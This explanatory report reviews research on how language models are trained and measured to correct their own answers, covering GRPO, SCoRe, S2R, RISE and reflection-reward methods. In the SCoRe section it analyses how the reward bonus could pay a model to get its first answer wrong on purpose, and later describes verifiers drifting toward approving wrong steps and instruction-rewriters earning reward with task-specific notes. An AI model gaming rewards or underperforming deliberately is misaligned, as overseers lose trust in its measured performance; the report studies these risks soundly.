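# How language models learn to correct themselves, and whether this is reflection

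## What self-correction is and how it is measured

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model revises an answer or reasoning step it wrote earlier. It succeeds when a wrong answer becomes right. A user can ask a model to review its work, or developers can train it to do so unprompted. This training usually uses mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result. Models trained this way often write "wait" or "hmm" partway through a solution and go back over a step. Some researchers think this text shows a learned ability to find and fix errors, while others think the phrases sound reflective but seldom change the answer.

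### How a model answers, and how training changes it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A hidden state may carry information that never appears in the written text. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as "this answer is correct" from the hidden state. They can also add a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the hidden state and observe how the output changes.

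A language model can't erase what it has written, so it can correct a mistake only by writing more text. In the older, two-turn form of self-correction, the model finishes an answer and then receives an instruction to review it. In newer models, the review mostly happens inside the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its final answer, and usually begins with a revision marker such as "wait". In this report, a review is confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

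Every such model begins as a base model, trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning then treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, and adjusts it to make rewarded text more likely. With a verifiable reward, a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with the known correct answer (the gold label), or by running a test suite or proof checker. Some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning, which is called zero-RL.

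The most common recipe in this literature is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem, and a checker gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then receives an advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes as

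$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. To keep the change small, training clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

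Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses. The deviation is small on these problems, so the rare answer that differs gets a larger advantage. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, while each right answer gets +1 when half are right. Dropping the division removes this extra weight but weakens the signal from hard problems that the model solves only occasionally.

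GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer containing "wait" turns out to be right, training makes that "wait" more likely along with every other token, whether or not it helped the model reach the answer. An increase in revision markers is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at revising.

A training signal is self-supervised when it comes from the model's own outputs rather than from gold labels. For example, the reward might go to the most common answer among the samples, or to answers the model gives with high confidence. The rest of GRPO can stay the same when the source of $R_i$ changes. In this report, "self-supervised refinement" means training with such a signal.

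### Detecting, locating and repairing

Correcting a mistake takes three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step, and repairing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured these separately in three older models, using 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its wrong solutions and repaired 29%. Evidently a model can repair an error that it does not report noticing, perhaps by solving the problem again and reaching a different answer.

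Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error was. Repairs fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 errors in the paper's figures, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models. A bad guess may anchor the model to the wrong step.

However, Li asked the detection question only about wrong solutions, so a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect either an ability to detect errors or a tendency to call solutions incorrect. The experiment also could not count the right answers that revision would have made wrong.

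The source of the feedback affects what a test of self-correction measures. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without outside help at the time of answering, such as a tool, a test result, a second model or a hint that the answer is wrong. A coding assistant that runs its code, reads the error message and fixes the bug is useful, but this isn't intrinsic self-correction because the interpreter detected the error.

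*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses an answer checker throughout training but withholds it at test time. Its setting still counts as intrinsic, because the definition rules out outside feedback only at the time of answering. The second-turn instruction does mention that there might be an error in the solution. Because the model gets the same instruction after right and wrong answers, this gives it no information about whether its answer was right, but it may well make the model more likely to change that answer.

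### Counting what changes

Kumar and colleagues report five measures that are now commonly used: accuracy at the first attempt, accuracy at the second, the difference between them, the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, before any training for correction, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The model went from wrong to right on 4.6% of the problems and from right to wrong on 15.8%, and the difference between these shares is the 11.2-point drop in accuracy.

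Those shares depend on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, therefore also computes a recovery rate, the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and a harm rate, the fraction of right answers that it breaks. With $\text{Acc}_0$ for first-attempt accuracy, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-\text{Acc}_0)\times\text{Recovery} - \text{Acc}_0\times\text{Harm}$$

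For Gemini, this gives a recovery rate of about 10% and a harm rate of 30%. The equation also shows why strong models can gain so little from revising their answers. At 95% accuracy, a model has nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than nineteen times the harm rate.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and then reviews all its answers. It changes 12 right answers to wrong ones. It also changes 20 wrong answers, 12 to right ones and 8 to different wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% both before and after the review, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show that the model changed 32 answers.

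*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 review its answers to the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark. The review repaired 12.75% of the answers and broke 13.25%, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. On GSM8K, Zhang found that Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and broke 31, while OLMo-3-7B repaired none and broke none, because the protocol had it choose between keeping and changing each answer and it kept nearly all of them. The net change in accuracy was about zero for both models.

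Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people listening for faint tones, gives a way to separate an alarm's quality from its readiness to go off. Treat a change of answer as the alarm. The hit rate $H$ is the fraction of wrong answers that the model changes, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the fraction of right answers that it changes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

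$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(FA)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the alarm separates errors from correct work, and a value of 0 means it doesn't separate them at all. The criterion, $c$, is positive for an alarm that seldom fires and negative for one that fires readily.

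In the example $H$ is 20/40 and $FA$ is 12/60, so $d'$ is 0.84 and $c$ is +0.42. The model does tell its errors from its successes to some degree, and still gains nothing. Suppose its sensitivity stays put, along with the 60% chance that changing a wrong answer repairs it, and only the criterion moves:

| Criterion $c$ | Right answers changed (of 60) | Wrong answers changed (of 40) | Repaired | Accuracy after |
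|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.22 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| +0.42 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| −0.42 | 30 | 32 | 19 | 49% |

With the same ability to detect errors, a model can gain slightly or lose eleven points, depending only on how readily it acts on the errors it thinks it has found. The model in the bottom row also makes by far the most repairs, so a researcher who published a selection of successful corrections could make it look the best of the three.

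Dong and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a different decision, whether a model should call a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly identical balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), though gemma rarely calls the tool and Phi calls it most of the time. They also shifted the criterion through training, with no significant change in sensitivity. If this carries over to self-correction, a model that revises more after training may not have become any better at spotting errors.

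Measured accuracy can also rise without any improvement in reasoning if the second attempt is merely easier for the grading program to read. The program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and it can fail because the model reached its length limit or copied a placeholder instead of filling it in. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits the measured gain into one part due to content and two due to format. Zhang's most dramatic result, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, may need the same analysis. Zhang scores unreadable answers as wrong, and because the initial score is so low for grade-school problems, much of the gain could come from format fixes.

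### The early claims and the reply

The optimistic results of 2023 came from prompting, with no change to the models' weights. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and use the comments to revise it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to code optimization, but by only 0 to 0.2 points in mathematics. The paper already reported that the difficulty in mathematics was largely in detecting errors. ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points.

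*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read on the next try. The method scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On the question-answering benchmark HotPotQA, however, the evaluator checked each answer against the correct one, so the agent learned between trials whether it had failed, though it never saw the correct answer.

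Huang and colleagues showed how much such a signal helps. They ran a critique-and-revise loop that stopped as soon as the answer matched the gold label, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the label, it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the same model gained 14 points with the label but fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round without it. GPT-4 also got worse on GSM8K without the label, falling from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. With the label, the loop never revises a right answer, so the harm rate is zero by construction. In the terms of the table above, the label is a perfect alarm, and the model only has to do the repair.

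Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains, which was an unclear first prompt. One Self-Refine task requires text that uses all of 20 to 30 given words, but this was made clear only in the feedback step, not in the original instruction. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 67.0% for the original method after self-correction. Adding self-correction to the improved prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

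They also pointed out that the extra computation a model uses to review its answer could instead be used to generate new answers and take a majority vote. In their test, several copies of a model debating one another reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this audit to the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They call a set-up unrealistic if it uses gold answers, and unfair if the first attempt is weaker than the available information allows. After sorting the studies this way, they found no major work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They see generating reliable feedback as the bottleneck, since models refine their answers well once they are told what is wrong.

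Their conclusion has exceptions, which people often omit when citing it. Self-correction worked with reliable outside tools, so Reflexion's programming results still count as correction with external feedback. It also worked after fine-tuning on large sets of feedback, and by prompting on tasks where checking is clearly easier than solving. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can then verify each name separately.

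### Prompted self-correction in 2026

Results from newer models are mixed. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, covering 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of them. These were 20 of 28 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried five review instructions on BoolQ with the first answers held fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. As the instructions pushed harder for switching, the number of correct answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected, which looks like a shift in the models' threshold for changing an answer.

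Stav and colleagues got much better results by choosing tasks based on how easily answers can be checked. Their clearest case is SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to verify. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% after one review, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. The BBEH subtasks with easier verification also showed larger gains on average. However, these comparisons are between two or three passes and one, so the question Huang and colleagues raised about the extra computation remains open.

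Medical answers are harder to check. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o review its answers for up to ten rounds. Its accuracy rose by one percentage point on questions from the US licensing exam, fell by nearly two on questions about research abstracts, and fell by less than one on a Spanish exam, a difference of two answers out of 244. GPT-4o accepted its first answer in more than 85% of cases.

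These results fit the exceptions that Kamoi and colleagues listed in 2024 rather well, since a prompted review helps where the model can check something. But they provide less evidence about models that already review their work inside a long reasoning trace. Gemini 3 Pro gained only one to three points on SAT and BBEH, and Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may have made its corrections before the first answer appears. Evidence about such models has to come from their training, traces and hidden states.

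### Three tests for reflective thinking

Saying that a model engages in "reflective thinking" is a stronger claim than saying that its accuracy rises after a second pass. It implies that the model detected its own mistake and that this led to the better answer. A model should pass three tests before it is described this way.

For a model to detect its error, something in its output or hidden states must distinguish wrong work from right work, and the test must include both. A $d'$ above zero would show detection, as would an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li's detection figures do not meet this standard because they lack a false-alarm rate.

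In self-correction, detecting an error causes the model to revise its answer. A model that rewrote every answer would repair some by luck, and a model might register an error internally but revise for an unrelated reason, such as a habit of writing "wait" every few lines. A correlation between detection and revision cannot rule this out, so experimenters have to strengthen, weaken or remove the error signal and see whether revisions change. Claude 3 Haiku shows why this test is needed. It detected 10% of errors but repaired 29%, so some repairs happened without detection, at least if its stated verdicts are a fair guide to what it registered.

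The improvement test measures whether revision makes the model's answers more accurate overall. Across its own first attempts, the model must correct more wrong answers than it introduces. The reference answers can't be used to decide when to stop revising, and the gain can't come from a poorly written first prompt or a more lenient answer format in the second round. A stricter version also requires revision to beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. The model in the 100-problem example passes the detection test but fails the improvement test, while a model that solves every problem again could pass the improvement test without detecting any errors.

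## The view that reinforcement learning can teach correction

A prompt to review an answer can only draw on habits the model already has. Standard training rewards good answers but gives the model almost no practice in finding mistakes in what it has just written. Some researchers therefore think correction needs its own training objective. DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that this may be unnecessary, because it began to re-examine its steps when rewarded only for final answers. The best-known method with such an objective is SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which Kumar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind in 2024 after two simpler approaches had failed.

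### Why examples of correction are not enough

The obvious way to teach correction is to show the model examples of it. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems twice, with an instruction to review in between. Following a method called STaR, they fine-tuned the model only on the cases where a wrong answer became right, and did this three times. They also tried Pair-SFT, which builds artificial examples by putting a right answer after a wrong answer to the same problem. For each method, they also made a larger training set that included pairs of right answers, to teach the model to leave right answers unchanged.

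| Training on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Every STaR example begins with a wrong answer, and the model trained on them changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. Adding examples in which both answers were right fixed this but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from either correcting answers or introducing new errors. Training seems to have changed how readily the model revises its answers, with little sign that the model got better at telling which ones needed revising.

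Kumar and colleagues blame two problems. One is distribution shift. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes the model makes. They found that during training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own. The same thing happened in programming. On MBPP-R, a test of repairing programs that another model wrote, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model reviewed its own HumanEval programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

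The other problem is behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best first answer and then leaves it almost unchanged. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text differed between the two attempts. The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

### Why a reward for the second answer also fails

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model practises on its current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore had the model answer twice and rewarded it when the second answer was right. Both attempts became more accurate, but the second did not improve more than the first, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

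A model can earn this reward in two ways. It can learn to improve a weak first answer, or it can learn to write its best answer immediately and repeat it. Both strategies earn full reward on the training problems, but only learning to improve answers helps on new problems, where some first answers will be wrong. Collapse into repetition also reinforces itself, because a model that rarely changes its answer rarely produces a successful change for training to reward.

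### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe's first stage makes repetition a poor strategy. Training rewards the second answer, $y_2$, and penalizes the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(y_2) - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $x_1$ is the problem, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for the first answer differ, and $\beta_2$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The model has to keep making roughly the same mistakes on its first attempt, so it can only get more reward by writing a second answer that improves on the first. This stage holds the first answer back because its aim is just to produce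 a starting point at which the model still changes its answer.

The second stage trains both answers. The first earns $r_1$, and the second earns $r_2$ plus a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number. A weak penalty still keeps both answers from drifting too far. With $\alpha = 2$, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second | Total |
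|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

When $\alpha$ is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more total reward than two right answers. Kumar and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 10, which makes the totals 11 and 2. A model that maximized the total would learn to get the first answer wrong on purpose and then correct it.

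The trained models show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, compared with 52.6% for the base model. On HumanEval, the trained model's first-attempt accuracy was 52.4% and the base model's was 53.7%, a difference of two programs out of 164.

The model probably doesn't learn to get its first answer wrong on purpose because Kumar and colleagues credit each answer only with its own reward. The first answer never receives any of the bonus, so a deliberate mistake only loses it a point. They also tried passing 80% of the second reward back to the first answer, with $\alpha = 1$. At those values, the first answer gets 1.6 for failing before a correct second answer and 1.8 if both are correct, but the model still collapsed into repeating itself. With $\alpha = 10$, failing first would have earned 8.8.

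The bonus, described as a reward for progress, also has the simpler effect of putting more weight on getting the second answer right. With $\alpha = 2$, the second answer's reward equals $3r_2 - 2r_1$. By the time the model writes that answer, $r_1$ can no longer change, so on average the $-2r_1$ term does not push the second answer in either direction. The remaining $3r_2$ term triples the weight on a correct second answer, and with $\alpha = 10$ the weight is eleven times as large as without the bonus.

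### What SCoRe achieved

In one published example, the model must find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7, given that $n$ leaves a remainder of 2. It reduces the problem to $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 8 = 192$ and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt it replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that SCoRe was especially good at fixing computational slips like this one, often by writing out more steps.

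On the 500 MATH test problems, the accuracy of the model trained with SCoRe rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The 29 repairs are 5.8% of all problems, but only 40% of the first answers were wrong, so the recovery rate is 14.5%, up from the base model's 10%. The harm rate changed much more, from 30% to about 2%. Reviewing lowered the base model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones.

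A stricter criterion for changing answers would, on its own, have lowered the repair rate too, unless the repairs got better. Even on the pessimistic assumption that SCoRe changed no wrong answers except the ones it repaired, its $d'$ is about 0.9, so it does change wrong answers more often than right ones. This does not prove that the model inspects its first answer and finds the fault. A model that solved every problem again would also change more of its wrong answers, because its answers vary most on the problems it finds hard.

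Repairs mattered more in programming. A model trained with SCoRe on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, solved 52.4% of HumanEval problems on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. It fixed 25 of its 78 failed programs and broke 5 working ones. The base model went from 53.7% to 56.7%, fixing 13 of its 76 failed programs and breaking 8 working ones.

Kumar and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of computation, having SCoRe correct its answers raised accuracy more than having it generate more of them. With 32 solutions per MATH problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and correcting each one raised it by 10.5. Further rounds of correction raised accuracy only slightly before it levelled off, perhaps because the model had trained on a single round.

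Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version, on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

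The most telling comparison is with the model trained on single answers, which has the best first attempt in the table but still loses accuracy when it reviews its work. This is good evidence that learning to answer is not the same as learning to correct. But the model loses only 2.4 points, whereas the base model lost 11.2, so ordinary reinforcement learning had already produced more than half of the improvement in self-correction credited to SCoRe. The evidence for SCoRe's individual parts is weaker. Without the bonus, for instance, the model solves nine fewer problems out of 500.

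### Rewarding the verdict

Unlike SCoRe, later methods require the model to output a judgement of whether its first answer was right, and reward it when that judgement is correct. This makes error detection easier to measure.

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to alternate between solving a problem and verifying its solution, until it writes that the solution is correct. They first fine-tune the model on a few thousand examples with one to four attempts each. The failed attempts come from the model's own answers, and harder problems have more of them. The researchers wanted verification to be more than solving the problem a second time. If 27 plus twice a number is 39, for example, the model should check its answer of 6 by substituting it for the number and seeing whether the total is 39.

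Reinforcement learning comes next and takes one of two forms. The outcome version gives the whole sequence +1 if the last solution is correct and −1 otherwise. The process version scores each step separately, giving +1 to a correct solution and +1 to a verification that agrees with the gold label.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH test problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after the fine-tuning, and to 84.4% after outcome training. The first gain is weak evidence that the model learned to correct itself. The base model scored just 58.3% on grade-school GSM8K problems, which is so low for a mathematics model that much of the gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. The transition rates are more informative. Outcome training raised the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected from 6.5% to 13.6%, and lowered the share of right first answers that it made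 wrong from 2.0% to 1.0%. With the weaker Qwen2-7B, the share corrected stayed at about 20%, and all of the improvement came from reducing the share made wrong from 8.4% to 3.9%.

Ma and colleagues also report how often the verdicts were right, how many wrong answers the model caught, and how often an approved answer was correct. If all three figures describe the same set of verdicts, they also determine the false-alarm rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this rate comes to about 40% after fine-tuning, 35% after outcome training and 23% after process training, with $d'$ at roughly 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve detection itself, and it makes sense that process training helped the most, since it rewards verdicts directly.

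The same calculation shows that a model's written verdict on its answer may have little effect on the final answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model rejected about 40% of its right answers but replaced only 2% of them with wrong ones. After most of the mistaken rejections, it presumably solved the problem again and reached the same answer.

Error detection carried over poorly to other subjects. Outcome training lowered the share of errors the model caught from 32% to 29% on FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, and from 75% to 72% on StrategyQA, a test of general knowledge. The repair rate still rose on both. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model may need training in a new domain to detect errors there.

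*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and judge solutions as separate tasks. The model solves a batch of problems, then scores some of its own solutions. It earns a reward for judging if its score matches the one the checker has already given. Both tasks update the same weights. The comparison model, called Zero-RL, gets the same training without the judging task.

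The judging scores rose spectacularly. But most of the solutions were wrong, so the last column gives the approximate score for calling everything wrong, assuming that every solution is in the required format:

| Qwen2.5 model | Problems solved by RISE | Verdicts right, Zero-RL | Verdicts right, RISE | Calling everything wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
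| 7B | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The smallest model's 48-point improvement could come entirely from switching from approving nearly every solution to rejecting nearly every one. Its Zero-RL version scores about what it would get by approving them all, and its RISE version about what it would get by rejecting them all. The 7B model gives better evidence on MATH, where its verdicts were right 83.8% of the time. It solved 74.8% of the problems, which is also the score it would have gotten by approving every solution. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, its verdicts were right 75.0% of the time, but rejecting every solution would have scored 87.5%.

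Better judging hardly improved the solving. The 7B model solved 42.9% of problems, compared with 41.7% for Zero-RL. Its verdicts were more useful when Liu and colleagues used them to weight a majority vote, which added 1.9 points for the 7B model with four samples per problem and 0.2 for the 3B model. Solving may have improved so little because the model seldom judges its work unless asked. Words such as "verify" and "recheck" appeared in 6.5% of the 7B model's solutions, up from 5.5%. The paper illustrates the benefit with a problem about the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The Zero-RL model "verifies" 222, even though a multiple of 30 must end in zero, while the RISE model verifies 2220. But the RISE model had reached 2220 before it started checking, so the check only confirmed its answer.

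### How a verifier can learn to approve too much

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied verification in models small enough to train many times. Their transformers have 1 to 16 million parameters, use no natural language, and solve multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles step by step. The model marks each step right or wrong after writing it, and retries any step it marked wrong.

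They prove, for a simplified version of this process, when such checking helps. Let $e_-$ be the fraction of right steps that the verifier rejects and $e_+$ the fraction of wrong steps that it approves. With unlimited attempts, checking raises accuracy exactly when

$$e_- + e_+ < 1$$

The verifier therefore only has to be better than guessing. In signal detection terms, its hit rate is $1-e_+$ and its false-alarm rate is $e_-$, so the condition is the same as $d' > 0$.

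Attempts cost something in practice. If the model proposes a right step with probability $\mu$, then a correct solution to an $n$-step problem takes on average

$$\bar T = \frac{n}{(1-\mu)\,e_+ + \mu\,(1-e_-)}$$

attempts. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right. A strict verifier that rejects half of the right steps and approves a fifth of the wrong ones solves a ten-step problem 39% of the time, but needs about 23 attempts. A lenient one that rejects a tenth of the right steps and approves three fifths of the wrong ones solves it 21% of the time in about 12 attempts. Without a verifier the model succeeds 11% of the time. The strict verifier is clearly better with unlimited attempts, but if training cuts the model off after 15, the lenient one may well earn more reward.

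Yu and colleagues observed this drift when they trained the multiplication models with GRPO and a reward for the final answer. The models rejected fewer right steps but approved more wrong ones. Accuracy rose on hard problems of the kind seen in training and barely changed on longer ones. They call the shift toward approval an optimistic bias, and suggest that it is easy to learn because adjusting a few parameters near the model's output is enough to make it approve more often.

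The RISE comparison contains a hint of the same bias in full-sized language models. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B judged 50.5% of its solutions correctly. Training on answers alone lowered this to 46.6%, even though the share of problems it solved rose from 17.5% to 41.7%. The new judging score is close to what the model would get by approving every solution. In the S2R models, by contrast, outcome training improved verification in both directions, so they caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers. These models had already learned a strict routine of solving and verifying, in which a rejection leads to another attempt at the whole problem, and this may be enough to keep the verifier useful.

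### Rewarding the reflection

Another group of methods rewards the text between the two attempts. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tell a model when it has failed, ask it to write a short reflection on what went wrong, and let it try again. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection tokens, setting the advantage of all other tokens to zero. This is meant to teach the model to reflect well in general, without teaching it the answers to particular tasks. Because the model retries only when an outside signal tells it that it failed, this is not intrinsic self-correction, and the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one.

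The experiments used function calling, where the model must pick a software tool and fill in its parameters, and Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target. On function calling, Qwen2-7B originally scored 66.4% on the first try and 69.4% after a reflection and a retry. After training, it scored 72.2% on the first try and 77.3% after the retry, slightly more than the 76.6% that the 72B model reached with a retry but without this training. The reflection and retry corrected about 9% of the 7B model's failures before training and about 18% after. The main results do not include a retry without a reflection, so some of these corrections may come simply from having a second try.

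First attempts improved by a surprising amount. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score before writing any reflection rose from 6.0% to 34.9%. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflecting improved the models' reasoning in general. Their results on MATH and GSM8K make this doubtful, because most scores changed by no more than a point, and Qwen2.5-7B lost about two points on each. It seems more likely that the reflections contained lessons about the task and that training encoded them in the weights. On function calling, for example, Qwen2-1.5B picked the wrong tool in 21.3% of cases after training, down from 33.9%, and made fewer format errors, but it got the parameters wrong exactly as often as before.

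Two papers apply similar ideas to agents, models that act over many steps. *R$^3$L* (2026) has an agent reflect and then retry. During training, a 7B model's retries beat its original attempts 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 36.5% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method also fine-tunes the model on corrections that a checker has confirmed, because models trained with similar methods but without this step lost the skill as training went on. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a model reads the record of a batch of tasks and rewrites the agent's standing instructions. Its reward is the agent's average score when the agent replays the same batch under the new instructions. The instructions are meant for future tasks, but a note that fits only the replayed tasks can earn as much reward as a general lesson.

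Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, start with models whose long reasoning traces are, in their view, full of superficial reflection. In the first step, Self-Critique Fine-Tuning (SCFT), the model critiques its own solutions and is trained on the critiques that reach the right verdict. They call this self-supervised because the model writes all the text, but they use gold labels to choose which critiques to keep, so it falls outside self-supervised refinement as defined here. The second step, RLERR, adds reinforcement learning. A stronger model such as GPT-4o reads the trace and scores its reflections from 0 to 10 on how truthful, constructive, specific, thorough and informative they are. A reflection that approves a wrong step or rejects a right one can score at most 2.

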